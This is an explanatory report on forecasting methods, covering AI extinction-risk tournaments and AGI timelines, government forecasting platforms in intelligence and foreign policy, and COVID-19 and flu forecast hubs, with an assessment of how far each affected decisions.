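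For questions resolving after 2030, the tournament used the method by asking participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say. Participants who predicted others best gave lower estimates of every extinction and catastrophe risk. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may already know one another's opinions. Giving high scorers extra weight would lower the risk estimates without evidence that the lower estimates are more accurate.

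### Questions settled by later opinion

Organisers can also make a vague question scorable by naming people who will judge the answer later. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question will be easy to score, but the score will depend partly on how well forecasters predicted Bostrom's judgement.

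LEAP, the expert panel, uses its own members as judges on a few questions. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match for actual progress at the end of 2030. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's first report described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a predicted share of panellists is not a probability. For example, someone certain that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is certain that the candidate will win.

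To see how much this matters, suppose a panellist believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. Her expected share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

The panel scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is 36%, although she believes the chance is 23%. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares. Under squared error and the same assumptions, an answer of 23% implies a belief of only about 4%. The reported figure could therefore reflect quite different beliefs about AI.

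The corrected report says that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction changed how the result was described, but it could not fix answers from panellists who had misunderstood the question. The question ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it. The institute defends the design because it allows scoring and separates a stubborn person's own view from their prediction of what their peers will conclude. The question was one of 18 in the report, and the institute replied that several pieces of evidence support each of the main findings. A better survey would also ask for each panellist's own probability, and score only the prediction about the panel.

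### Conditional trees

Forecasters can also look for earlier events that should change the long-run estimate. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, named earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change the estimate substantially, and said what the estimate would become after each event. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions, and eight superforecasters forecast them.

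The researchers ranked the questions by how much the answer would change a forecaster's estimate on average. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 0.4% and thinks a warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing. If the sign would raise the estimate to 2.2%, its absence must lower it to 0.2%, because 0.1 × 2.2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.4%. The average change is 0.36 percentage points. A sign that would raise the estimate to 20% but has a 0.1% chance of appearing would change it by about 0.04 points on average, so it is much less useful to track.

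Questions from the interviews that resolved by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Those platforms don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction, so the comparison overstates the method's advantage. Even the most informative question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would prove ineffective, was expected to resolve only 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The next best was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year.

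Superforecasters tended to find concrete harms most informative, while experts also valued evidence about whether developers could make advanced AI pursue the goals they intended. Officials who wait for evidence that would persuade the superforecasters may therefore not act until after a disaster.

The study was small, and forecasters spent at most a minute on many of the questions. The method also measures how people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how they will. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check this as the questions resolve, starting in 2030. They also found the process laborious, and suggest asking fewer questions per interview or using language models to help.

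### Eliciting tiny probabilities

All these methods rely on people being able to distinguish 0.4% from 0.04%. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds. The two versions may also have shown different example probabilities, so the answer format may not explain the whole difference.

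A Forecasting Research Institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, because experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Nobody had tested that. The tournament's background material also listed seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, which may have moved answers towards 5%.

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute's request for ideas, explains why estimates of very small probabilities are unstable. People usually treat such a small chance as zero, but tend to overestimate it when asked to think about it. The institute planned to test better ways of asking. One candidate is a scale of familiar rare events, such as being killed by lightning, though the choice of events could influence the answers.

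Forecasters can also break an event into steps, but small errors in each step multiply. If a catastrophe requires six steps and a forecaster gives each a 30% chance, the overall probability is 0.07%. At 40% per step, it is 0.41%, nearly six times as high. Some tournament participants borrowed a published multi-step estimate and substituted their own numbers, so any bias in its structure would have spread to their forecasts.

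### Dates for AGI

Forecasts of AGI have a further source of disagreement, which is that people use the term for different things. The main estimates are these:

| Forecasters | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |
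| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, same survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The panel's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Combining the two answers gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, which become 20% and 60% without that condition. The panel's date for an even chance is therefore in the late 2050s. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

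AI researchers' forecasts in the survey depended heavily on the definition. The median researcher expected full automation of labour 69 years later than machines that outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires businesses to adopt the technology as well as machines that can do the work. Changing how the survey asked about a single definition moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. Researchers also expected machines that outperform people at every task 13 years sooner than in the previous survey, a year earlier.

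The AI Futures Project expects a much earlier date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with AI causing about 80% of the acceleration. They converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Extrapolating recent trends in several ways gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The runs of their own model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median date of February 2027.

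The group revised its forecasts quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely moved and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they saw a speed-up that even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance. Revising after such a surprise is reasonable, but the surprise also shows that the model was missing something, and they have not settled what. The figure behind the revision is uncertain too, since METR's own range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3.

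Checking a scenario's early steps helps only up to a point. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, later revised to 75%. Yet by November they estimated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. The early checks could not show which measure mattered more for the date of AGI.

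The panel made its forecasts in April and May, before METR's estimate, so some of its disagreement with the AI Futures Project may come from older information. The panel's next forecasts of when AGI will arrive will show how much.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". As with defence scenarios, planners would prepare for both an early date and a late one. The evidence that should make them switch plans depends on the policy. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, while programmes for displaced workers can wait for changes in the labour market. Planners then don't have to settle whether the date is 2047 or 2050. But a government with a limited budget still needs at least a rough idea of how likely each scenario is to decide how much to spend on it.

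### Acting on estimates eight times apart

Officials should first check whether the disagreement affects their decision. Suppose a government values avoiding extinction caused by AI at $10 trillion, and a safeguard would remove 1% of the risk. By the cost-loss rule, the safeguard is worth $100 billion multiplied by the probability of AI extinction. That is $380 million at the superforecasters' 0.38% and $3 billion at the experts' 3%. A $200 million safeguard is worth buying on both estimates, and a $5 billion one on neither. The disagreement affects the decision only if the safeguard costs between $380 million and $3 billion.

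For a $1 billion safeguard, the official needs a probability of at least 1%. If *w* is the weight they give the experts' estimate, their own probability is

0.38% + *w* × 2.62%,

which reaches 1% when *w* is about 24%. They should therefore buy the safeguard if they think there is at least a one in four chance that the experts' figure is the better one. This weighted average gives high estimates a lot of influence, since giving only a 5% weight to someone who claims a 50% risk would add about 2.5 percentage points. Officials therefore have to decide whose estimates to include, and short-run accuracy scores can't yet make that choice for them.

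People who disagree about probabilities may still agree about priorities. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% versus 2.13%). Yet when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The institute suggests they may have thought AI risk was underfunded. In a survey after the tournament, when superforecasters divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending on any of the risks, they gave nuclear risk the most.

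The same comparison works for dates. If a safety standard would take until 2039 to write and enforce, the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance that AGI will arrive first. That may be reason enough to start now, even for an official who thinks the AI Futures Project is wrong. If the project is right, the official also needs measures that can take effect within months.

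## Checking use by governments in security and foreign policy

The American and British governments each built a forecasting platform for their own officials. Thousands of people took part, but both platforms have closed. A public platform that several American institutions ran in turn, hoping to supply forecasts to US policymakers, has also closed. The best documented case of a government using forecasts is in the Czech Republic, where ministries drew on a study that included forecasts of how many Ukrainians would arrive after Russia's invasion.

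### The classified American market

In 2010, IARPA and an office under the U.S. Director of National Intelligence opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network. Government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance traded on geopolitical events, using points instead of money, which avoided conflicts of interest. A Pentagon plan for a market in such events had collapsed in 2003 amid controversy about betting on national security. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

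IARPA funds research, so it needed another agency to run the prediction market permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, took over the market but later returned it to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that a permanent service fell outside their mandate, and the funding expired in 2020. The Economist reported in April 2021 that no American intelligence agency had an active forecasting tournament.

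By one interviewee's estimate, analysts cited the market's forecasts in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports while it ran, or about two a year. Even 20 would be only one citation for every 9,500 forecasts, and a citation shows only that a forecast got into a report that a policymaker might have read. The forecasting polls that came out of ACE had even less effect. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training module, but none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put the polls' forecasts into a finished report.

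According to Lawfare, IARPA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a dozen forecasting programmes between 2008 and 2018, and nearly all of them ended despite promising results. One of them had been credited with predicting protests in Brazil in 2013 and Venezuela in 2014.

### What insiders blamed

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people between June 2021 and May 2022 to find out why the agencies had used the market and the polls so little. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to an ambassador and a national security adviser, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. Many cited more than one obstacle.

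| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 of 25 | Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office had the job of promoting them |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest | 14 | Percentages seemed to have little bearing on the choices officials faced |
| Doubt that the method worked | 12 | Few people knew the platforms' record |
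| Difficulty of use | 2 | Busy analysts had no time for a new tool |
| Unexplained methods | 2 | People distrusted numbers when they couldn't see the reasoning |

Some analysts also had reasons to avoid the market. It gave a junior analyst's opinion the same weight as a senior analyst's, and one interviewee suspected that middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. Another interviewee, a former analyst, had assumed that the platform's users were bored colleagues without real jobs.

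The ranking of obstacles is less certain than the percentages suggest. The researchers asked how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, then inferred the obstacle from each answer. That question tends to draw answers about offices and budgets. All the interviewees already knew about the market or ACE, so the study can't show how many analysts had never heard of either. The difference between 15 and 12 people is also too small to mean much.

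The lack of explanation may matter more than its low ranking suggests. Asked a different question, most interviewees said that a forecast in an intelligence report should come with an explanation of its method, participants or evidence. One said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, which neither the market nor ACE had collected systematically.

Many interviewees thought a single senior official could solve most of these problems by insisting on seeing the forecasts. Analysts would then have a reason to cite them, for instance in the President's Daily Brief, the agencies' intelligence summary for the president. One interviewee thought a few examples of forecasts changing high-level decisions would persuade analysts more than any study of accuracy. Sixty per cent wanted to require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement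 with them. Others expected such a rule to lead to box-ticking.

*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) also reports 25 interviews. The two publications share an author, Michael Horowitz, and quote nearly the same remark from an interviewee about allies' different assumptions, so they almost certainly draw on the same interviews and aren't independent evidence. Horowitz had also worked on the Good Judgment Project. *A Roadmap* came from Perry World House, a policy research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, with funding from Open Philanthropy.

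Ciocca and colleagues add three reasons, from a previous Perry World House report, why earlier American efforts stalled. The programmes advanced the science of forecasting without a clear user in mind. Their benefits were harder to see than those of, say, a stealth aircraft. And the agencies that buy technology wanted a more finished product than the researchers had money to build.

Their interviews also showed that the agencies' official vocabulary conveys little. Since 2015, "likely" has meant a probability of 55% to 80% in American intelligence reports. When asked what "moderately likely" meant, most interviewees gave figures between 50% and 75%. Most said they would rather have a percentage, so a dislike of numbers is less likely to explain officials' lack of interest.

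### From Foretell to a read-only archive

The closest thing to a replacement for the classified market began outside government as Foretell, a public forecasting site run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes Foretell's subject as technological competition between America and China. In February 2022 Foretell became INFER, under the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security and Cultivate Labs, the company that built the software. Open Philanthropy provided the initial funding.

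INFER seemed to have the senior backing that the interviewees considered essential. In 2021, Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, announced that the National Intelligence Council would launch a new forecasting platform. Ciocca and colleagues describe INFER's public site as the first of three, with the other two, for the civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, due later in 2022. But when INFER moved to the RAND Corporation in February 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) still described the classified sites only as a goal. The sites that would have put forecasting inside the agencies therefore seem not to have opened by then.

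RAND relaunched the platform under its own name in September 2024. Its researchers could now put questions to the crowd and use the answers in work for government clients. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) gives several examples:

- A team studying Russian disinformation asked about its influence on Germany's 2025 elections.
- Researchers on China's chip industry asked about its progress with lithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon, and compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts.
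- Researchers on African security planned to use forecasts in published commentaries.
- An unnamed US government body asked about economic crises, the South China Sea, Syria and Chinese AI.

In each example, a researcher or official had asked for the forecasts, which usually wasn't the case with the classified market. But RAND described most of the benefits as still to come. It said the lithography forecasts, for instance, "will help inform proposed policy actions". The forecasts for the government body contributed to a wider effort to make decision-makers aware of unlikely but serious events. RAND didn't report any decision that an official had made differently because of the forecasts, and it was describing its own programme after less than a year.

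In May 2025, RAND (2025) still aimed to make the RAND Forecasting Initiative the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions, and forecasters were still making predictions there in September. The initiative has since ended, and RAND gave neither a date nor a reason in its closing notice. Good Ventures' two-year gift for the platform, made in August 2024, would have run out around August 2026, and Coefficient Giving had closed its Forecasting Fund that March. A loss of funding would fit that timing, but RAND has published nothing confirming it.

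The platform is now a read-only archive. Over seven seasons, 3,433 forecasters made 200,901 forecasts and wrote 183,752 rationales. RAND scored 298 of the 409 questions it published. The archive keeps each scored question's result, the changes in the crowd's forecast and the forecaster rankings, but the comments are no longer available.

Those rankings use a relative Brier score, which compares forecasters with one another on the same questions. For example, RAND's 50 selected "Pro" forecasters consistently beat the crowd in 2024. This shows that RAND could identify its better forecasters. The first level of evidence requires forecasts to beat a simple alternative, such as assuming that nothing would change, and the result doesn't show that they did.

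### Cosmic Bazaar

Britain's platform, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that leads work on analytic standards in British intelligence, ran it, again with software from Cultivate Labs. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecast whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date or how far COVID-19 rates would fall. They could use only public information, and a leaderboard ranked them by accuracy.

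The Economist reported that the site drew more than 10,000 forecasts in its first year, from 1,300 people in 41 government departments and several allied countries. About 200 of them forecast each month, on 30 to 40 open questions. By early 2023 the number of forecasters had reached 2,000.

Ciocca and colleagues presented Cosmic Bazaar in 2022 as a possible "model for success", citing its broad participation and the anonymity of its forecasters. They had no evidence about whether it influenced decisions. Its results weren't public, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, so outsiders couldn't check its accuracy either. Participation alone is weak evidence of usefulness, since the American market had also attracted thousands of people, many of whom took part because they enjoyed it.

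In February 2023, INFER (2023) announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would ask the same questions about biofuels, AI and the future of the internet, and compare the answers. Adam Russell, a scientist at the Maryland laboratory that ran INFER, said that both platforms had already had a "positive impact" on policy and decision-making, but he gave no example. The exercise was small, and none of the leading forecasters in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration* answered more than six questions. The exercise could have shown whether officials and the public made different forecasts, but not whether ministers noticed the forecasts.

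The Swift Centre's executive director, who used to work at the British Treasury, has written that Britain closed its internal market and that the American agencies ended theirs. Samotin and colleagues confirm the American closure. The best confirmation for Britain is Ingber's interview with Adam Siegel, chief executive of the market's supplier, Cultivate Labs, in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*. Ingber reports that the British market, Cosmic Bazaar, has ended but that its forecasting work may start again. It must have closed after the joint exercise began in 2023. The reason is unclear, so the closure doesn't prove that officials found the forecasts useless.

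The American interviewees gave an average probability of 74% that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. Ciocca and colleagues thought this probably reflected Cosmic Bazaar's apparent success and INFER's coming launch. That period hasn't ended, but neither reason for optimism remains.

### The Czech refugee forecast

Czech Priorities, a think tank in Prague with ties to the effective altruism movement, had already picked a team of 60 proven forecasters through a large tournament funded by a state agency. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its forecasters quickly estimated how many refugees would come to the Czech Republic. Czech Priorities used the estimate to create two planning scenarios, of 300,000 and 500,000 people, while widely circulated figures were in the tens of thousands. More than 430,000 people had arrived by the end of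 the year.

Czech Priorities and PAQ Research used the scenarios in a study of how to integrate the refugees. According to Czech Priorities, several ministries used the study to design support for housing, education and employment. The error in the circulating figures was large enough to matter for all three, since a ministry that planned for 90,000 people, near the top of "tens of thousands", would have planned for about a fifth of the number who came.

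This is the strongest of the government cases, because the forecast was accurate, reached the right officials and contributed to a document that they used. But the account comes from the people who made the forecast, not from the ministries, and it doesn't show what the ministries would have done without the forecast. The study also contained policy analysis, so officials may have used its advice on schools and paid little attention to the scenarios. And the government could count the refugees as they registered, so it would soon have discovered that the low figures were wrong.

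The benefit of the forecast therefore depends on how much earlier it led the ministries to prepare. If they would have raised their plans anyway after the first 200,000 registrations, its benefit was the weeks gained before that point. Those weeks could have been valuable, since finding housing and teachers takes time. A dated draft of a ministry's plan from before the study would help to show how much the forecast changed.

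Czech Priorities then tried to repeat this deliberately in a tournament it ran with Metaculus from October 2022 to March 2023. Czech Priorities' *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* reports that the tournament had 54 questions, almost all written with 16 public institutions and ministerial departments. The organisers met each partner several times to find out what it needed, gave forecasters about three weeks to answer its questions, and then delivered a written report and held follow-up meetings. They also drafted emails that officials could send to colleagues about the results.

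The partners included the Czech ministries of health, education, justice, and labour and social affairs, and Slovakia's finance ministry. Their questions covered insolvency, the demand for teachers, the end of the COVID-19 epidemic and accommodation for Ukrainian refugees, among other subjects. Few concerned catastrophic risks, partly because Czech Priorities had chosen not to work in foreign policy and intelligence, where it had fewer contacts.

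The organisers' account, written while the tournament was still running, includes no other case like the refugee study. Partners who chose a subject because it would be generally useful, or because it would support an argument they were already making, usually had too little incentive to act on the forecast. The organisers advised forecasters to contribute predictions to analysis or strategy already under way. They also warned that officials who spend hours writing questions and then can't act on the answers may come to dislike forecasting.

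Good forecasts on narrow policy questions were also hard to get. The number of weekly forecasters fell from about 160 to 40 over the tournament, partly because the questions were complex and many would not resolve in time to earn a reward. The questions most likely to affect a policy were about very specific statistics that few volunteers wanted to research. Czech Priorities concluded that public tournaments are better for finding talented forecasters, and that a standing team of proven forecasters should then answer officials' questions quickly.

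Forecasting has also contributed, though less directly, to the Czech national research funding strategy. One basis for the strategy is a 2021 study of global trends, in which Czech Priorities used forecasting tournaments as a supplementary method. It is unknown how much the forecasts affected the strategy.

### How far each programme got

The table grades each programme by the five levels of evidence: accuracy, reaching a decision-maker, use, a changed decision and a lower risk.

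| Programme | Accuracy | Furthest level beyond accuracy with any evidence | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified American market | Better than analysts' reports in one disputed comparison | Reached decision-makers, through 10–20 cited reports | One interviewee, in Samotin and colleagues |
| ACE polls | Strong | None for the forecasts, though the training module circulated | Interviewees in the same study |
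| INFER and the RAND initiative | Selected forecasters beat the crowd | Reached RAND researchers and one government body | RAND |
| Cosmic Bazaar | Results not public | Claimed effect on decisions, without an example | A partner in the joint exercise |
| Czech refugee scenarios | The outcome fell between the two scenarios | Used by ministries, as part of a study | Czech Priorities |
| Czech tournament for ministries | Many questions too long-range to score during it | Reached the partners that had asked for them | Czech Priorities |

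There is no good evidence that any of the programmes changed a decision, or therefore that any of them reduced risk. Intelligence agencies keep much of their work secret, so a forecast may have changed a decision without anyone outside knowing. But many of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed had worked inside the system, and they reported no hidden successes and described analysts who rarely looked at the forecasts.

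### Whether better questions would have helped

The Swift Centre's director blames the forecasting community as well as governments. The director led the Treasury team that handled the economic response to the war in Ukraine and has since run forecasting workshops for several British departments. The director says forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of questions that officials never asked, while senior officials often don't know which risks they should be watching. People who build AI forecasting tools have also told the director that their users want help choosing questions more than they want probabilities.

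The second complaint is that before advice reaches a British minister, senior officials and the minister's private office check it, and they are likely to send back a bare percentage as too technical. The director worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. A probability is more useful earlier, when advisers who have been using words like "likely" write down numbers and find that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart. This improves the reasoning in the final memo, even if the memo contains no number.

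The director's third complaint is about money. Funders spent tens of millions of dollars on platforms and research reports that, in the director's experience, few officials had read or even heard of. The Bank of England and the team that trains Britain's roughly 50,000 policy officials both wanted workshops, but the director couldn't find the money to run them or to cover costs during the customers' six-month purchasing process. A year later, a funder paid the Swift Centre to study what was stopping governments from using forecasts.

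The director has an interest in arguing that funders neglect the sort of service the Swift Centre provides, and the evidence is one person's experience. The grant records do support the complaint about money, since most of the large awards went to platforms, panels and research, but they don't show that workshops would have done better. The director reports that the Swift Centre's own work drew record engagement, but high attendance at a workshop doesn't prove that it changed a decision, just as high participation in Cosmic Bazaar didn't.

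Others agree that the choice of questions was a problem. One of the American interviewees thought that forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo to the administration that took office in 2025, argues that IARPA favored questions that were easy to write and settle over questions relevant to policy. IARPA had good reason to do this, since it was testing whether crowds could forecast accurately and needed many quick results. But this left the agencies with an accurate method and few forecasts that anyone needed.

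The Czech tournament suggests that better questions may not be enough. Its organisers did much of what the critics recommend. They started from officials' needs, wrote the questions with them, explained the results and followed up. Yet their interim account, written before the follow-up was complete, reports that partners who had picked a subject because it was generally useful, or to support an argument, usually had too little reason to act. The refugee forecast differed mainly in timing, since ministries needed to plan for arrivals immediately and a study was already being written for them. It is harder to find a decision that someone has to make soon and that a probability could change than to find willing officials, which *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* reports was usually not the main problem.

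The critics are less convincing when they play down accuracy, because small differences in probability can matter when the risk is a catastrophe. The $20 million safeguard in the worked example was worth buying at a forecast of 2% but not at 0.25%. The Swift Centre's director says that decision-makers don't care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another, and one American interviewee said that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. They may be right about many choices. But an official who has never compared the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent can't see why the difference matters in a case like the safeguard. Forecasters would therefore have to supply the decision threshold along with the probability, which the platforms were not designed to do.

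American researchers are still trying to fit forecasting into the agencies' routines. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (2026) advises combining it with the structured techniques analysts already use to test their judgements. The Federation of American Scientists wants a simple procedure for officials to request forecasts, followed by a review of how each forecast influenced the decision and what happened next. Such a review would cost little compared with building a platform, and would give future evaluators better evidence than interviewees' memories of how many reports cited the market.

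## Checking use in epidemic response

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has collected competing flu forecasts since the 2013–14 season through a programme called FluSight, whereas the American intelligence agencies never settled which office should run a forecasting platform permanently. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of these forecasts. In April 2020, CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up a larger version of FluSight for COVID-19.

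### How a forecast hub works

A forecast hub collects predictions of the same quantities, in the same format, from many independent teams. Each week, teams in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub predicted reported deaths, cases and hospital admissions in each state over the following weeks. A case forecast consisted of seven numbers. The team gave cases a 2.5% chance of being below the lowest number and a 97.5% chance of being below the highest. Those two numbers form a 95% prediction interval, which should contain the outcome 95% of the time.

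The hub combined the submissions into an ensemble by taking the median of the teams' figures at each of the seven points. If three teams put their upper limits at 900, 1,500 and 4,000 cases, the ensemble's upper limit was 1,500.

The Brier score works for yes-or-no questions, so the hub scored forecast ranges with the weighted interval score. For an 80% interval, the penalty is a tenth of the interval's width plus the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If 1,300 people die, a forecast of 800 to 1,200 gets a penalty of 40 + 100 = 140, while a forecast of 600 to 1,400 gets 80. If 1,000 people die, the narrower forecast gets 40 and the wider one still gets 80. The score averages such penalties over all of a team's intervals, and lower is better. The hub also scored a baseline, which predicted that each coming week would match the last one, with a range based on past weekly changes.

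### Accurate on deaths, unreliable on cases

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble's error on deaths was 39% lower than the baseline's, and it was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes, compared with 31% for the worst model. The ensemble was rarely the best model for any one forecast, but it was in the top half more than three quarters of the time.

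Across all teams, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead, and the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead had roughly three to four times the one-week error. The models' advantage over the baseline also grew, because the baseline assumes no change and that assumption becomes less accurate further ahead. The most accurate model had 30% less error than the baseline one week ahead and 43% less four weeks ahead.

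The averages don't show how the forecasts performed in the weeks that mattered most to hospitals. Models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. In some of the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes.

Forecasts of cases were much worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million of them in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline at state level. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, the 95% intervals contained less than half of the outcomes. Although the baseline always predicted a flat line, it beat most teams while cases were rising or falling because its ranges were wide enough to allow for change and theirs were too narrow.

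Other countries' hubs had the same trouble. In Germany and Poland, the ensemble did not beat the baseline on cases three and four weeks ahead, according to *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* reports that official forecasts were generally good but tended to overshoot peaks and underestimate the start of new waves.

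Deaths were easier to predict than cases because people usually test positive weeks before they die, so forecasters could already see the cases that would lead to deaths. The same delay makes death forecasts less useful, since they mostly concern people who are already infected. Case forecasts would leave more time to act, but no signal that came before cases was good enough to base them on.

### Whether people did better than models

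Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, asked people to forecast the same quantities as that hub's models. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's forecasts had 11% less error than the models' ensemble for cases and 26% more for deaths. This fits the American results, since models can predict deaths from earlier cases, while cases also depend on behaviour and policy, which people may judge better. But the crowd was small, with a typical forecast combining six people's answers. Most participants came from or through one London research centre, and the only two who took part every week were among the researchers running the study. In a British follow-up, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, the crowd and the European hub's ensemble were about equally accurate.

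Evidence on whether people forecast new outbreaks better than models is mixed. Bosse and colleagues cite a study in which people beat models on two American flu seasons but did slightly worse on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that had only just reached the Americas. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) covers 442 people's forecasts from the first months of the 2022 epidemic. Individuals underestimated its size, but their combined forecast beat three simple statistical models two to eight weeks ahead, though not one week ahead. The comparison did not include a hub of specialist models.

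Two studies co-written by staff of forecasting companies are more favourable. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod et al., 2021), 562 volunteers made forecasts about 19 diseases over 15 months, and their combined forecasts were well calibrated. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk et al., 2022) found that pooled human forecasts often beat computational models.

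Prediction markets have not improved epidemic forecasts so far. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) found that Polymarket prices were less accurate than most individual FluSight models in early 2026. When they combined the market with the ensemble, the mixture with the best Brier score gave the market no weight.

### What officials did with the forecasts

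CDC published the COVID-19 ensemble every week and used it in official communications. Officials also routinely received case forecasts in government updates on the epidemic. Neither Cramer and colleagues nor Lopez and colleagues, whose teams included CDC staff, names a decision made because of a forecast. They were studying accuracy, though, so there may have been such decisions that they had no reason to mention.

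The best documented decision was to stop using some of the forecasts. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* records that in September 2021 the hub cut its main ensemble's case forecasts to one week ahead and its hospital forecasts to 14 days. In December, CDC stopped posting case forecasts. As Omicron spread, actual cases fell outside the 95% interval of the last posted set in most places, at every forecast horizon. Routine scoring let the agency find the failure and withdraw the case forecasts, but this left officials without them just as the largest wave began.

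Virginia's health department sponsored a forecasting tournament on Metaculus. In a thank-you message that Metaculus published, a department official wrote that the state was "better able to navigate the Delta and Omicron waves" because of the forecasters' work. The official didn't name a particular decision that the forecasts influenced, so the message is weak evidence that they had an effect.

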